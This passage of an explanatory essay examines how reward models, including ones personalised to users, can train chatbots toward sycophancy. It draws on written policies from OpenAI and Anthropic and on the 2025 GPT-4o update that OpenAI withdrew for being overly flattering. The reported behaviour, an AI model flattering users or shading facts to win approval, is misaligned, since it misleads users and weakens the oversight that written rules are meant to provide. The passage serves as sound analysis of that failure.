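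By this rule, Omar's past choices could make his reply shorter or friendlier, but they couldn't change the £200. He could still ask for a story in which credit cards charge no interest, because that would be an explicit request. A user-conditioned reward model relies entirely on inferences from past choices or profiles. A developer who trained a chatbot on its scores and wanted to follow OpenAI's rule could let the personal part of the score influence tone and style, but not factual claims.

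In August 2026, OpenAI also clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). For example, a user might ask which antibiotic will cure a cold. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a target and acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow it.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out even white lies, as well as false impressions that Claude deliberately creates through selective framing or technically true statements. A reply written to please Omar could therefore break the rule even if every sentence in it were true. Claude may still choose what to emphasize and how to say things kindly, and fiction or role-play that the user has asked for doesn't count as lying.

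A written rule doesn't stop a reward signal from training a model to behave differently. The February 2025 version of the Model Spec contained a rule against sycophancy. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists it among the defaults that only explicit instructions can change. Two months later, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and described the chatbot's new default personality as "overly flattering or agreeable" (quoted in Peters, *OpenAI says its GPT-4o update could be 'uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress'*).

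OpenAI explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account in May 2025, it added that the update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Results from its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

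The GPT-4o update changed the chatbot's behaviour for everyone, so it is evidence about pooled feedback, not user-conditioned reward models. OpenAI said ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. The flattery was conspicuous partly because so many people saw it at once. A user-conditioned model trained on the same ratings might flatter only the people who reward flattery, who would be the least likely to complain.
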